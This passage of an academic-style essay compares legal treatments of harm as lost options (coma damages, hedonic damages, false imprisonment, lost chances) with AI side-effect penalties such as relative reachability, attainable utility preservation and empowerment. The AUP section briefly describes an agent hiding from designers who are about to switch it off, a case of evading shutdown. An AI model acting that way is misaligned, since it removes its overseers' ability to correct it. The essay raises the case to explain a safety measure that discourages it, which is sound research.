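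But a judge who awards damages is deciding how much one person must pay another, which is different from deciding how badly someone was harmed. In 1941 the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, ruled in *Benham v Gambling* that a dead person's estate should receive only a small sum for the years of life lost. Awards had been rising fast, and in *West (H.) & Son Ltd v Shephard* (1963) Lord Reid described the ruling as based on policy. Parliament abolished this kind of award in 1982, and the Law Commission's *Damages for Personal Injury* (1995) lists it as "defunct". Bereaved relatives can still claim for some of their own losses. The small awards and their later abolition don't show that the English think death is harmless.

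### Claimants who cannot know what they have lost

English courts award damages for pain and suffering and for loss of amenity, meaning the loss of ordinary activities and pleasures. Someone in a permanent coma feels no pain and receives nothing for it, but judges disagree about whether she should receive much for loss of amenity. The table gives the awards for non-financial losses in five cases. In *Tan Kok Lam v Hong Choon Peng* (2001), the Singapore Court of Appeal reviewed the three English cases before deciding its own.

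| Case | Claimant | Awareness | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wise v Kaye* (England, 1962) | Woman of 20 | None | £15,000 |
| *West v Shephard* (England, 1963) | Woman of 41 | Slight | £17,500 |
| *Lim Poh Choo* (England, 1979) | Doctor of 36 | Barely any | £20,000 |
| *McDougald v Garber* (New York, 1989) | Woman of 31 | Disputed | $2 million, then a new trial |
| *Tan Kok Lam* (Singapore, 2001) | Woman of 67 | None | 80,000 Singapore dollars |

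In *West v Shephard*, three of the five judges upheld the award. Lord Morris reasoned that unconsciousness rules out only losses a person has to feel and does not undo "the actuality of the deprivations". The Singapore judges gave the example of a man who loses a leg and his mind in an accident. They thought he should surely receive substantial damages for the leg even though he cannot appreciate its loss, so they saw no reason to treat the loss of his mind differently.

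Lord Reid dissented, although his description of the loss was close to the option-based account. He thought people usually mind the opportunities they lose more than the injury itself. But he also thought an injured man's feelings about his loss generally matter more to him than the loss, so a man who feels nothing should get less. The other dissenter, Lord Devlin, suspected his colleagues wanted the wrongdoer to pay for the gravity of the injury rather than for the suffering it caused.

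In *Skelton v Collins*, the High Court of Australia sided with the dissenters by four to one and allowed only a moderate sum. Justice Menzies, who disagreed, came closer than the other judges to saying that harm is lost ability. He called the loss of capacity to live the life one could otherwise have lived "the fundamental loss", from which others, such as lost earnings, follow. This capacity included being able to suffer and endure as well as to enjoy. He found it odd to award £15,000 to a disabled man who was conscious and free of pain, but only £5,000 to a man with the same disability who was also permanently unconscious.

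In *McDougald v Garber*, New York's highest court took a different view from the English judges. Emma McDougald suffered severe brain damage from lack of oxygen during an operation. The trial judge told the jury that she could receive damages for the lost pleasures of life even if she was unaware of losing them. The jury awarded 3.5 million dollars for those pleasures and one million for conscious pain and suffering. The judge replaced both awards with a single award of two million.

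The appeal court ordered a new trial on this part of the damages. Chief Judge Wachtler wrote for the majority that money can never restore a lost ability but can give the injured person some solace, unless they cannot spend it or even enjoy giving it away. He accepted the paradox that a doctor who caused worse brain damage might pay less, and thought this seemed wrong only because of a wish to punish the doctor. The majority required the injured person to have only "some level of awareness", because they feared that finer distinctions would lead to speculation.

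In *McDougald v. Garber*, Judge Titone replied that losing the capacity to enjoy life is an objective fact, like losing an eye. He also thought the majority's test was inconsistent with its own reasoning, since a claimant with slight awareness could recover damages despite being no more able to benefit from the money than a claimant with none.

The judges disagreed mainly about what damages are for. The majority did not find that a coma is harmless, and even a welfare account based on feelings implies that McDougald's injury was terrible if she would otherwise have had decades of pleasure. Because a coma takes away both abilities and enjoyment, such cases cannot show which loss people regard as the harm.

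A claimant who loses an ability but stays happy is a better test. In *West v Shephard*, Lord Pearce imagined a disabled man who is as happy reading by the fire and talking to friends as he would have been playing golf, and said he would not reduce the man's damages. Lord Reid agreed that a brave man who finds new outlets should not receive less than one who doesn't.

This supports the option-based account, but the judges also had practical reasons for ignoring happiness. Pearce thought happiness was too vague and variable to measure damages by. The Singapore judges quoted a warning from the same case against making "a long face" the safest way to win a large award. For these reasons, even a judge who believed that only feelings matter could refuse to measure each claimant's happiness.

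### Damages for lost capability

Many American courts let juries award hedonic damages, which compensate for lost enjoyment of life. If injured people largely return to their earlier mood, as some adaptation studies suggest, juries may be awarding money for unhappiness that will not last. In *Illusory Losses*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) argued that juries are likely to make this mistake because a trial focuses their attention on the injury, while the injured person often stops thinking about it. He made an exception for conditions that people cannot ignore, such as chronic pain, anxiety and depression.

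Sunstein thought that people can lose a capability without losing happiness, and that courts should still compensate them for the lost capability. Under his proposal, a violinist who went deaf but remained as cheerful as ever would be compensated for no longer being able to hear music, but not for unhappiness. Sunstein also proposed guidelines for civil damages, which could make awards more consistent. Someone would still have to decide how much hearing is worth compared with, say, walking, and whether it is worth more to a violinist.

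The legal scholars John Bronsteen, Christopher Buccafusco and Jonathan Masur defend an account of welfare on which only feelings ultimately matter, and a capability is valuable because of the experiences it leads to. They can attribute the intuition that the cheerful violinist has still lost something to a mistaken forecast, like healthy people's guesses about dialysis. This explanation is harder to apply to the colostomy patients, who knew what their condition was like.

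Bronsteen and his colleagues also argued that claimants who have adapted emotionally by the time they negotiate may settle for less. In response, Rick Swedloff re-examined the evidence that people adapt and asked how litigation itself affects claimants. If adaptation is weaker than Sunstein and the hedonists assumed, awards for lost enjoyment may often be justified, and courts would have less need for a separate award for lost capability.

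Bagenstos and Schlanger (2007), in *Hedonic Damages, Hedonic Adaptation, and Disability*, objected that hedonic damages present disability as a tragedy and distract attention from the inaccessible buildings and prejudice that cause much of disabled people's disadvantage. To win these damages, a claimant often has to testify that her life is now worse, and repeating this may slow her recovery or persuade her that it is true.

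Bagenstos and Schlanger did not trust juries to identify which claimants were really unhappy. In one case they discuss, an escalator cut off a boy's toes, and there was evidence that he was happy. By their account, the jurors and appeal judges disregarded this evidence because they were sure he would be miserable when he was older and could not play football for his school.

They would still award damages for pain, medical care, equipment, personal help and the opportunities that society closes to disabled people. They accepted that their proposal would leave a gifted amateur pianist who lost her hands without compensation for the joy of playing. But in a footnote they suggested that courts might compensate her for having fewer pleasures to choose from, through damages for permanent impairment.

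Their argument does not rule out Sunstein's proposal, because a court can pay for a lost capability without assuming that the claimant is unhappy. A published price for each missing ability might still suggest that disabled people are worth less. Barnes's distinction between lacking an ability and losing one partly answers this concern. The court could pay the pianist for having to give up the piano without implying that people born without hands have worse lives.

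The amount also depends on when the court measures the loss. Before an injury, most people would demand a great deal of money to accept it. Afterwards, someone who has adapted might need much less to feel compensated. Bagenstos and Schlanger draw on work by Edward McCaffery, Daniel Kahneman and Matthew Spitzer, who argued that either sum could reasonably count as the actual harm. Using the earlier sum rather than the later one gives more weight to people's dread of disability and less to the experience of those who live with it.

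Juries are closer to the public than judges are, but their awards depend partly on the verdict form. In *Measuring damages for lost enjoyment of life* (2003), Susan Poser, Brian Bornstein and Kiernan McGorty asked mock jurors to award damages under three sets of instructions. The first did not mention lost enjoyment of life as a distinct loss. The second explained it but asked for a single sum for all non-financial losses, and the third explained it and asked for a separate sum for it. Explaining the loss raised the total award only when jurors also had to award a separate sum for it.

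Mock jurors who gave a single sum may already have considered lost enjoyment, in which case those with two blanks to fill may have counted it twice. Or the extra blank may have made jurors take seriously a loss they would otherwise have neglected. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. It also did not compare a happy claimant with an unhappy one who had the same injury, which would test more directly whether jurors award money for lost abilities or for feelings.

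### Detention that nobody notices or minds

Locke's contented man in the locked room has a counterpart in the law of false imprisonment, which lets people sue over unlawful detention. In *Murray v Ministry of Defence* (1988), the House of Lords considered whether people must know they are being detained to have a claim. Soldiers in Northern Ireland had kept a woman in her house for about half an hour before telling her she was under arrest. She lost because the judges thought the soldiers had acted lawfully, and she had in any case known that she could not leave.

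Lord Griffiths nevertheless said that detaining someone unlawfully is false imprisonment even if the person never notices, because individual liberty is so important. But he added that a person who was unaware of the detention and suffered no harm could normally expect only nominal damages. Locke's sleeper would therefore normally receive a token sum, which would recognize that he was wronged but not compensate him, because he wasn't harmed.

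People who know they are being detained may still receive only token damages. In *Lumba* (2011), the Home Office had held foreign prisoners for deportation under a secret policy that contradicted its published one. Most of the nine Supreme Court judges found that this was false imprisonment. But the Home Office could and would have detained the two claimants under the published policy, so each received £1. Three judges would have awarded a modest sum to recognise the importance of the right.

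The prisoners in *Lumba* knew that they were locked up and had lost most of the options that a free person has. They received almost nothing because the judges assessed damages by comparing their situation with what would have happened without the unlawful policy, and they would have been just as confined. The judges did not use this counterfactual baseline to decide whether the Home Office had wronged them. An option-based account with the same baseline also gives a loss of zero, so *Lumba* fits the account as a measure of compensation but not as a test of wrongdoing.

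A person's contentment became central in a dispute about care homes. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects people from being deprived of their liberty without legal safeguards, including a speedy court review. In *Cheshire West* (2014), the Supreme Court had to decide whether this protection applied to three adults who lacked the mental capacity to choose where to live. One was a young woman who was devoted to her foster mother and had never tried to leave home on her own.

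Under the majority's "acid test", people who could not make the decision for themselves were deprived of their liberty if they were under continuous supervision and control and were not free to leave. It made no difference whether they objected, how ordinary their home was, or whether the restrictions were for their benefit. Lady Hale wrote that "a gilded cage is still a cage". Applications to authorise such arrangements in England rose about tenfold in the following year.

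On 2 June 2026, seven UK Supreme Court judges unanimously overruled *Cheshire West* in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026). Northern Ireland's health minister wanted to change the official code of practice so that people without legal capacity could consent to their living arrangements by expressing their wishes and feelings. The question put to the judges concerned only consent, according to passages reproduced in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* (2026), but they also rejected the acid test altogether.

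The UK Supreme Court identified six errors in the earlier ruling. Among other things, it held that courts must consider whether the person complies with the restrictions, how normal the setting is, and what the restrictions are for. Courts must also ask whether other people are confining the person or whether the limits come from her medical condition. Someone who lacks legal capacity can still give valid consent if she understands her situation well enough to know and communicate whether she is happy with it. If there is serious doubt, a court should not infer consent.

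The acid test was close to an option-based one, since it depended on whether a person could leave, not whether she wanted to. Under the new approach, how she experiences her situation matters, as it would in a welfare account based on feelings. But the judges did not adopt such an account. They were interpreting earlier decisions of the European Court of Human Rights and defining when legal safeguards apply, not when someone has suffered harm.

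Critics think contentment is a poor reason to remove those safeguards. Three charities that took part in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation" (Local Government Lawyer, *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*). Wells (2026), in *The Discipline of Reasons*, argues that the ruling may permit breaches of Magna Carta's guarantee against detention except by the law of the land.

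Adaptive preferences make the objection stronger. A woman who has spent most of her life in one care home may be happy there partly because she has known little else. Under the acid test, an independent review could look for a less restrictive home that would suit her better. If a court now treats her contentment as consent, she may lose that review, and she is unlikely to complain about missing an option she has never heard of.

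### Choices that doctors take away

Doctors can take away a patient's important choice without confining her. Tsachi Keren-Paz, a scholar of private law who adopts Raz's idea of autonomy, distinguishes three ways a patient can lose autonomy. She may lose the chance to consent to something she would have accepted. She may end up in a situation she would have refused. Or a physical injury, such as blindness, may limit what she can choose afterwards. Courts routinely compensate for physical injuries but have had trouble with the other two losses.

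In *Chester v Afshar* (2004), a surgeon did not warn a patient that her back surgery carried about a 1 or 2 per cent risk of serious nerve damage, which she then suffered. She conceded that she would have had the operation later, when the risk would have been the same. The House of Lords still let her recover damages for the physical injury, by three votes to two, largely to protect patients' right to make an informed choice.

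The claimant in *Rees v Darlington Memorial Hospital NHS Trust* (2003) was practically blind and did not want children. A surgeon performed her sterilisation negligently, and she later had a healthy son. The House of Lords refused to make the hospital pay for bringing him up, but awarded her £15,000 for the loss of her choice not to become a parent, in addition to damages for the pregnancy and birth. Any parent in her position would receive the same sum, however much the choice had mattered to them.

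Keren-Paz argues that courts treat the less serious loss as the more serious one. The patient in *Chester* lost only a chance to reconsider an operation she would have accepted, but she received full damages for her injury. The mother in *Rees* received a modest fixed sum for having to live a life she had taken steps to avoid. The comparison is not quite fair, because the damages in *Chester* were for injured nerves and don't show how much the judges valued the lost choice itself.

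In *Shaw v Kovac* (2017), the Court of Appeal refused to award a separate sum for a patient's loss of autonomy. The patient, an elderly man, had died after a heart operation whose risks his doctors had not properly explained, and his estate had already received damages. Keren-Paz thinks that the decision, read narrowly, leaves room for such awards in other cases, but accepts that the judge who wrote the main opinion would probably reject them.

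Singapore's Court of Appeal also refused to treat lost autonomy as a kind of damage in *ACB v Thomson Medical* (2017). A fertility clinic had fertilised a woman's egg with a stranger's sperm instead of her husband's. The judges thought autonomy was too vague and contested to be a basis for damages, and they would not make the clinic pay the full cost of raising the child. Instead, they recognised a loss of "genetic affinity", the parents' wish for a child biologically related to both of them, and valued it at 30 per cent of that cost.

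The parents in *ACB* had made one of the most important choices of their lives, and the clinic thwarted it. Attainable value can represent this as the loss of a plan that mattered greatly to them. But the court awarded compensation only after describing the loss more narrowly, as the loss of biological kinship. Similarly, in *Yearworth v North Bristol NHS Trust* (2009), where a hospital had let cancer patients' frozen sperm thaw, English judges treated the sperm as the men's property, although Keren-Paz thinks the more important loss was the choice to have children.

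Legal scholars disagree about whether courts should continue to avoid compensating lost autonomy directly. In *Should Lost Autonomy be Recognised as Actionable Damage in Medical Negligence Cases?*, Purshouse (2015) argues that they should, because a general right to damages for lost autonomy would conflict with the limits courts already place on negligence claims for psychiatric injury and purely financial loss. Under such a right, almost any careless act that spoils someone's plans could lead to a claim.

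Parchomovsky and Stein (2019) take the opposite view in *Autonomy*. They argue that violating a person's right also takes away a choice that belonged to that person, and that losing that choice can be worse than the physical harm, as in many cases of sexual harassment. To keep the number of claims manageable, they would require the violation of some other legal right, dismiss trivial claims, and refuse to compensate the same loss twice. The first limit would exclude someone who lost a valuable option that nobody owed her. Their proposal is therefore closer to Raz's account of harm than to the simpler view that losing an option is harmful in itself.

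### Lost chances of recovery

Mr Gregg's doctor told him that a lump under his arm was harmless, but it was cancer. The mistake delayed his treatment by nine months and, on the figures the courts accepted, reduced his chance of surviving for ten years without the disease from 42 to 25 per cent. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the House of Lords decided by three votes to two that he could not recover damages for the lost chance. He probably would not have been cured even with prompt treatment, so he could not prove that the delay had prevented a cure.

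Under this rule, a patient who loses a 51 per cent chance of recovery can receive full damages, while one who loses a 49 per cent chance receives nothing. Lord Nicholls, who dissented, thought this indefensible because both patients have lost something real. The majority worried about the consequences of changing the rule. Lady Hale pointed out that claimants could recast most injuries as lost chances, and that people who now receive full damages might then receive only a proportion.

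The highest court in Massachusetts accepted proportional damages in *Matsuyama v Birnbaum* (2008). A doctor had failed to diagnose a patient's stomach cancer, and the patient died. The jury found that the patient had a 37.5 per cent chance of survival when the doctor was negligent, and valued the full loss from his death at 875,000 dollars. His family therefore received 0.375 × 875,000 = 328,125 dollars for the lost chance. The court reasoned that the doctor had taken the chance itself from him, but limited its ruling to medical negligence. If the negligence had left him with some chance of survival, the jury should have subtracted that from the 37.5 per cent before calculating damages. By the same method, Mr Gregg would have received 42 − 25 = 17 per cent of full damages.

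Massachusetts therefore measures this loss in nearly the same way as an account based on expected attainable value, using money to represent the value of the outcome. English judges had used similar reasoning long before *Gregg*, in a case that resembles Perry's example of the abducted contestant. In *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), a woman was one of 50 finalists in a beauty contest that offered 12 acting jobs. The organiser did not give her a fair opportunity to attend the last interview. Nobody could say whether she would have won, but the judges let her keep the £100 a jury had awarded her for the lost chance.

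The organiser had promised her that chance in a contract, whereas Mr Gregg had to prove that his doctor had caused a physical injury. English judges have been most willing to compensate people for a lost option when they could connect it to a contract, as in *Chaplin*, to property, as in *Yearworth*, or to an injured body, as in *Chester*. When claimants could show none of these, the judges often agreed that the lost option mattered but awarded a token sum, a fixed sum or nothing. The size of the award is therefore a poor guide to how valuable the option was to the person who lost it.

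Mr Gregg was still alive when the House of Lords decided his case, about ten years after the misdiagnosis. His expected attainable value had fallen when his doctor sent him home untreated, but he had since survived for roughly the period the statistics covered. If he had lived in Massachusetts and claimed for the lost chance, a court would have had to decide whether he had lost a 17 per cent chance of a cure or only been exposed to a danger he escaped.

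## How AI side-effect penalties measure lost options

A robot's designers must decide in advance what counts as damage, whereas a court can wait to see what became of Mr Gregg. The designers can't list everything that might go wrong. Someone who rewards a robot for carrying boxes quickly may forget to mention the vase in its path. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, defines a side effect as a disruption of the environment that the agent (the robot or program that acts) does not need to cause to achieve its objective. Breaking the vase is a side effect because the robot could have gone around it, but breaking eggs to make an omelette is not, because the robot has to break them.

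Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, deal with both cases by subtracting a penalty from the reward for the task:

total reward = task reward − β × (deviation of the new state from a baseline state)

The designer should choose β so that the penalty outweighs the time the robot saves by walking through the vase, but not the reward for making the omelette. A flat ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette too. The designer still has to decide how to measure deviation, and Turner's theory of impact began as an attempt to work out what that measure should track.

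### Turner's theory of impact

Turner compares how events affect people and the Pebblehoarders, imaginary robots on a distant planet that value collections of pebbles. If all their pebbles turned into obsidian blocks, which they consider worthless, it would be a catastrophe for them but would hardly matter to people. People would be horrified to learn that humans were being tortured on another planet, but a Pebblehoarder wouldn't care. A traffic jam, however, is bad for almost anyone stuck in it, wherever they are going. A meteor hitting the Earth would be bad for everyone there, including any visiting Pebblehoarder, because being killed would stop it from hoarding pebbles.

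Turner treats impact as a change in how well someone can get what they want, so it depends on their goals. An event has value impact if it matters only to agents with particular goals, and objective impact if it matters to agents with almost any goal. A promotion can have both, since the extra money is useful for many purposes but the new position matters only to someone who cares about it. The distinction resembles Feinberg's distinction between ulterior and welfare interests.

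Turner contrasts this theory with the idea that impact depends on how much the world changes physically. Rearranging stars that nobody could ever reach would be an enormous change but would not matter to us. Being locked in a room matters a great deal, even though it alters hardly any objects. These examples are a good reason not to base a penalty on how many things a robot moves or breaks.

The theory is about beliefs, though, so it differs from an account of harm. The people on the distant planet were being tortured before the news arrived, so the news changed only our estimate of how well the world was going. Turner accepts this and says that people feel an impact when they revise their beliefs about how well they can get what they want. But a penalty should also cover losses that people never discover, so it has to measure their actual ability to get what they want.

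The theory is supported by introspection. Readers imagine each event for a few minutes, then judge how big a deal it would be. Turner tried the questions on friends and reported that the intuitions made sense to about 20 people, but warned that some conclusions might hold only for people with similar minds. Turner still put the probability that the theory describes how people feel impacted at 95 per cent.

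One reader disagreed and imagined a planet of aliens whose joy and suffering exactly cancel out by the reader's own values. Destroying the planet wouldn't change the reader's ability to get what they wanted, but it still felt like a big deal to them. Turner replied that, under those assumptions, it felt only like learning a new fact. Introspection can't settle this disagreement, and nothing else could either if the claim is tautological, as Turner concedes.

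### Counting the states that remain reachable

Relative reachability, the penalty that Krakovna and colleagues propose, leaves out what anyone wants. It depends on which states of the world the agent can still bring about, where a state is a full description of the situation. They define the reachability of state *y* from state *x* as

*R*(*x*, *y*) = the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve.

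A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and *N* is the number of steps the agent takes to get from *x* to *y*. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes states count less the longer they take to reach. When γ is 1, *R* is the best available chance of ever reaching *y*.

The obvious penalty, 1 − *R*(*s*, *b*), measures how hard it is to get from the current state *s* back to the baseline state *b*. It reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is no higher than for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot that must push a box out of its way. Whichever way it pushes, it cannot return both itself and the box to their starting positions. The penalty is therefore no higher if it pushes the box into a corner, where the box will stay for good.

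Relative reachability solves this by comparing the reachability of every state:

penalty = (1/*n*) × Σ max(0, *R*(*b*, *y*) − *R*(*s*, *y*))

Here *n* is the number of possible states, and Σ adds up the result for each state *y*. The "max" keeps newly reachable states from cancelling out lost ones. Pushing the box into a corner now gets a larger penalty than pushing it along the wall, because it makes every state in which the box is somewhere else unreachable.

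The choice of baseline can also give a robot bad incentives. Suppose a robot works in a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer, and *b* is the state in which the robot started. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore that state, so the robot can avoid a penalty by taking the dish off the belt. Now suppose the robot's task is to rescue a vase from the belt, and *b* is the state that would have existed if the robot had never acted. The vase would have broken in that state, so the robot can collect its reward for the rescue and then avoid a penalty by putting the vase back on the belt to break.

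To avoid both problems, Krakovna and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing at that step alone. They also project both cases forward, so that the robot gets a penalty for putting a vase on a conveyor belt that will break it two steps later. With this baseline, a robot that locks someone in a room gets the penalty only once, because doing nothing at later steps would also leave the door locked.

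### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) uses goals where relative reachability uses states. In the version that Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) present in *Conservative Agency*, the designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random and which it never has to pursue. The penalty for taking action *a* in state *s* is

penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|,

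where ∅ means doing nothing. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the total reward, with later rewards discounted, that the agent could expect on auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* now and pursued that goal as well as possible afterwards. The vertical bars turn every difference into a positive number, and Σ adds up the differences for all the auxiliary goals. The agent then maximises

*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × penalty(*s*, *a*) / Σ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅),

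where *R*(*s*, *a*) is now the reward for its actual task and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing by the total it could achieve after doing nothing makes the penalty independent of the units in which the designer happened to write the goals.

Suppose two auxiliary goals are worth 6 and 4 to the agent if it does nothing, and 3 and 5 if it takes some action. The values change by 3 and 1, so the penalty before scaling is 3 + 1 = 4. The values total 10 if the agent does nothing, so if λ is 0.5, the agent's reward for the action falls by 0.5 × 4/10 = 0.2.

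The goal that improved from 4 to 5 adds to the penalty, even though an improvement doesn't seem like harm if harm is a loss of ability. Turner and colleagues include gains because they want people to be able to correct the agent. If the agent's designers are about to switch it off, hiding from them would leave it far more able to pursue its auxiliary goals than doing nothing. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from hiding. If the designer counts only losses and uses one auxiliary goal for each state, AUP becomes a form of relative reachability.

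These formulas measure the agent's own ability to pursue goals. Turner and colleagues expect designers to make mistakes when they specify a task, then correct the robot and set it to work again. But a factory robot that has smashed expensive equipment cannot do the right job even after the correction. Nobody knows beforehand what the right job will be, so Turner and colleagues rely on the tendency of abilities to rise and fall together. Spilt paint or a broken machine interferes with many tasks, so a robot that stays able to pursue random goals will probably also stay able to pursue the right one.

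The penalty measures changes in the robot's abilities, so basing it on Turner's theory about people requires assuming that actions which leave the robot's abilities unchanged usually leave people's abilities unchanged too. Turner was less confident in the method than in the theory, and gave a 65 per cent probability that some version of AUP would solve side-effect problems for an extremely wide range of real-world tasks performed by AI systems less capable than humans.

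### Measuring control in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, propose a measure of how much control an agent has, whatever its goals. They treat the link between its actions and its later observations as a communication channel and measure the channel's capacity:

empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*) over all ways of choosing actions.

*A* is the agent's action, or sequence of actions, and *S* is what it senses afterwards. Their mutual information, *I*(*A*; *S*), is the average number of bits we learn about *S* from knowing *A*. It equals *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S*|*A*), the uncertainty about *S* before we know the action minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. An agent whose actions make no difference to what it senses has zero empowerment.

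If nothing happens by chance, knowing the action removes all the uncertainty. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction also called *Empowerment*, show that the formula then reduces to log₂ *n*, where *n* is the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Eight states give three bits, and a single state gives none. Empowerment therefore ranks situations in the same order as counting options does. For a commuter who has a blue car, gaining a red car adds as much empowerment as gaining a train, if she can tell the two cars apart.

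Salge and colleagues also connect empowerment with people's preferences. They note that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open, and would rather be rich, healthy and free than poor, sick and imprisoned. They suggest that being prepared is part of the reason in each case. But health also feels better than sickness, so these preferences are weak evidence that people care about control for its own sake.

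Researchers disagree about whether a safe machine should have more empowerment or less. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues considered having machines minimise their own empowerment, since a machine with more control can have larger side effects. Turner and colleagues object that the result depends too much on how the designer encodes the machine's actions. Others have considered machines that increase the empowerment of the people they assist.

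### A robot locks a door

A woman is in the study of a four-room flat. A robot locks the only door between her side, which has the study and bedroom, and the other side, which has the kitchen and bathroom. If a state is just the room she is in, the lock cuts the number of states she can reach from four to two.

We can apply relative reachability to her, with no discount and the unlocked flat as the baseline. She can still reach the study and the bedroom, but the reachability of the kitchen and the bathroom has dropped from 1 to 0, so the penalty is ¼ × (0 + 0 + 1 + 1) = ½. Her empowerment falls from log₂ 4 = 2 bits to log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If we compute AUP for her with four auxiliary goals, each worth 1 for reaching a particular room, the penalty is also ½ before multiplying by λ.

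But Krakovna and colleagues and Turner and colleagues compute these penalties for the acting agent, which here is the robot. The robot has the key, so it can still reach every room. If unlocking the door takes one extra step and we use the discount of 0.996 per step from Turner and colleagues' experiments, the robot's ability to reach the kitchen falls by only 0.4 per cent. With no discount, AUP records no loss.

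| Measure | Whose ability its designers measure | Result for the woman | Result for the robot with the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | The acting agent's | Penalty of ½ | No penalty |
| AUP | The acting agent's | ½ with one goal for each room | No penalty, or a very small one |
| Empowerment | That of whichever agent is being studied | From 2 bits to 1 | Stays at 2 bits, given time to unlock the door |

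Adding goals that concern the woman may not help. If one auxiliary goal is for her to be in the kitchen, the robot can still achieve it by unlocking the door and letting her through. AUP would penalise the robot for throwing away the key, because that would reduce its own abilities. The robot's abilities would rise if the lock kept her away from its off switch, and AUP could penalise that too if it projected far enough ahead. The woman loses the same two rooms in all three cases, but the penalty depends on how the lock affects the robot.

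A designer could compute AUP from the woman's abilities instead of the robot's. But a penalty on every change would discourage the robot from letting her out, because that would change her abilities as much as locking her in did. Penalizing only her losses would fix this. The designer would also need a model of what she can do and what she knows, whereas a robot can estimate its own abilities from experience.

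The model would have to include her goals as well, if the penalty is to measure attainable value. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, compare empowerment with a measure called individual power, which Heitzig and Potham developed:

individual power = log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)^ζ

*C*(*g*) is the probability that the person would achieve goal *g* if she pursued it, and Σ adds up the results for every goal she might have. The exponent ζ gives extra weight to goals she would achieve reliably, but it makes no difference in the flat, where every probability is 0 or 1. If she might want to be in any of the four rooms, her individual power falls from 2 to 1 when the robot locks the door, just as her empowerment does. If she could only want to be in the study or the bedroom, her individual power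 stays at log₂ 2 = 1.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that high empowerment does not guarantee that people can achieve their goals. A robot that maximised a person's empowerment might give her a control panel with many useless settings rather than a simple one that does everything she could want. They also consider an interface rewired so that every attempt to reach a goal produces the wrong result. A lift would be like this if each button now led to a different floor. The passenger could reach as many floors as before, so her empowerment would not change, but she would keep arriving at the wrong one until she worked out the new arrangement.

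### Definitions based on outcomes

Under the definition Richens and colleagues use, whether the locked door harms the woman depends on what happens that afternoon. If she stays in the study reading and would have done so with the door open, her utility is the same either way and the harm is zero. If she needs medicine from the kitchen and can't get it, the harm may be very large.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an action's expected utility minus the default's equals the action's expected benefit minus its expected harm. Adding ten units each of harm and benefit to an action therefore doesn't change how a machine that maximises expected utility ranks it, so they subtract a separate penalty for harm.

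Avoiding harm in this sense differs from avoiding risk. In one of the paper's examples, Alice invests 80 dollars and can expect a return of about 100 dollars, with a standard deviation of 100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return her 80 dollars, or make a trade that adds 10 dollars whatever happens and so never harms her. Cancelling removes all the risk, but it harms her if the investment would have returned more than 80 dollars, a probability of about 58 per cent. Multiplying the investment harms her only if the return is negative, a probability of about 16 per cent, though the loss could then be enormous.

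Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, use a default level of utility instead of a default action:

harm = max(0, min(*d*, *u*′) − *u*)

Here *u* is the utility of what happened, *u*′ is the utility of what would have happened under an alternative action, and *d* is the default. An action counts as harmful only if it caused the outcome. If there are several alternatives, the amount of harm is the largest that any of them gives.

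They illustrate the formula with a restaurant bill of 100 dollars, where the default is the customary tip of 20 dollars and the waiter's utility is a hundredth of the tip. If the customer has only 5 dollars and leaves 1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she has 30 dollars and leaves 20, the harm is zero, although the waiter would have been better off with 30. Because of the default, the formula doesn't count failing to be as generous as possible as harm.

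Beckers and colleagues think Richens and colleagues are wrong to use no treatment as the default, because it implies that a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. They re-examine Richens and colleagues' two treatments, taking a cure as the default and comparing each treatment with every alternative. Treatment 1 fails to help 40 per cent of patients, and half of those, or 20 per cent of all patients, die. If the effects of the treatments are independent, Treatment 2 would have cured 80 per cent of the patients who die, so Treatment 1 harms 0.2 × 0.8 = 16 per cent of all patients rather than none.

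Beckers and colleagues count everyone Treatment 2 kills, including those the disease would have killed anyway, so their figure is 20 per cent, twice that of Richens and colleagues. *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, an earlier paper by Beckers and colleagues, gives a similar example. A military drone bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. It still seems clear that the drone harmed the refugees, as Perry thought the first fire harmed the owner of the house.

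The default can also depend on what a patient is used to. In one example, medication keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery would probably restore him to full health (a utility of 1) but might kill him. If the default is full health, giving him medication harms him by 0.5. If he has taken it for years and 0.5 has become his default, the medication does not harm him. Beckers and colleagues see this flexibility as an advantage because it explains why a doctor might not operate on a stable patient, but it also reintroduces the problem of adaptive preferences.

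### Three treatments that form a cycle

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, show that choosing whichever of two treatments harms fewer patients can lead in a circle. Their invented example concerns people with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active. They rank six outcomes from 1 (worst) to 6 (best):

| Treatment | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
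|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die (rank 1) | 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (rank 4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (rank 2) | 1/2 recover with side effects (rank 5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multiple drug-resistant tuberculosis (rank 3) | 1/6 recover without side effects (rank 6) |

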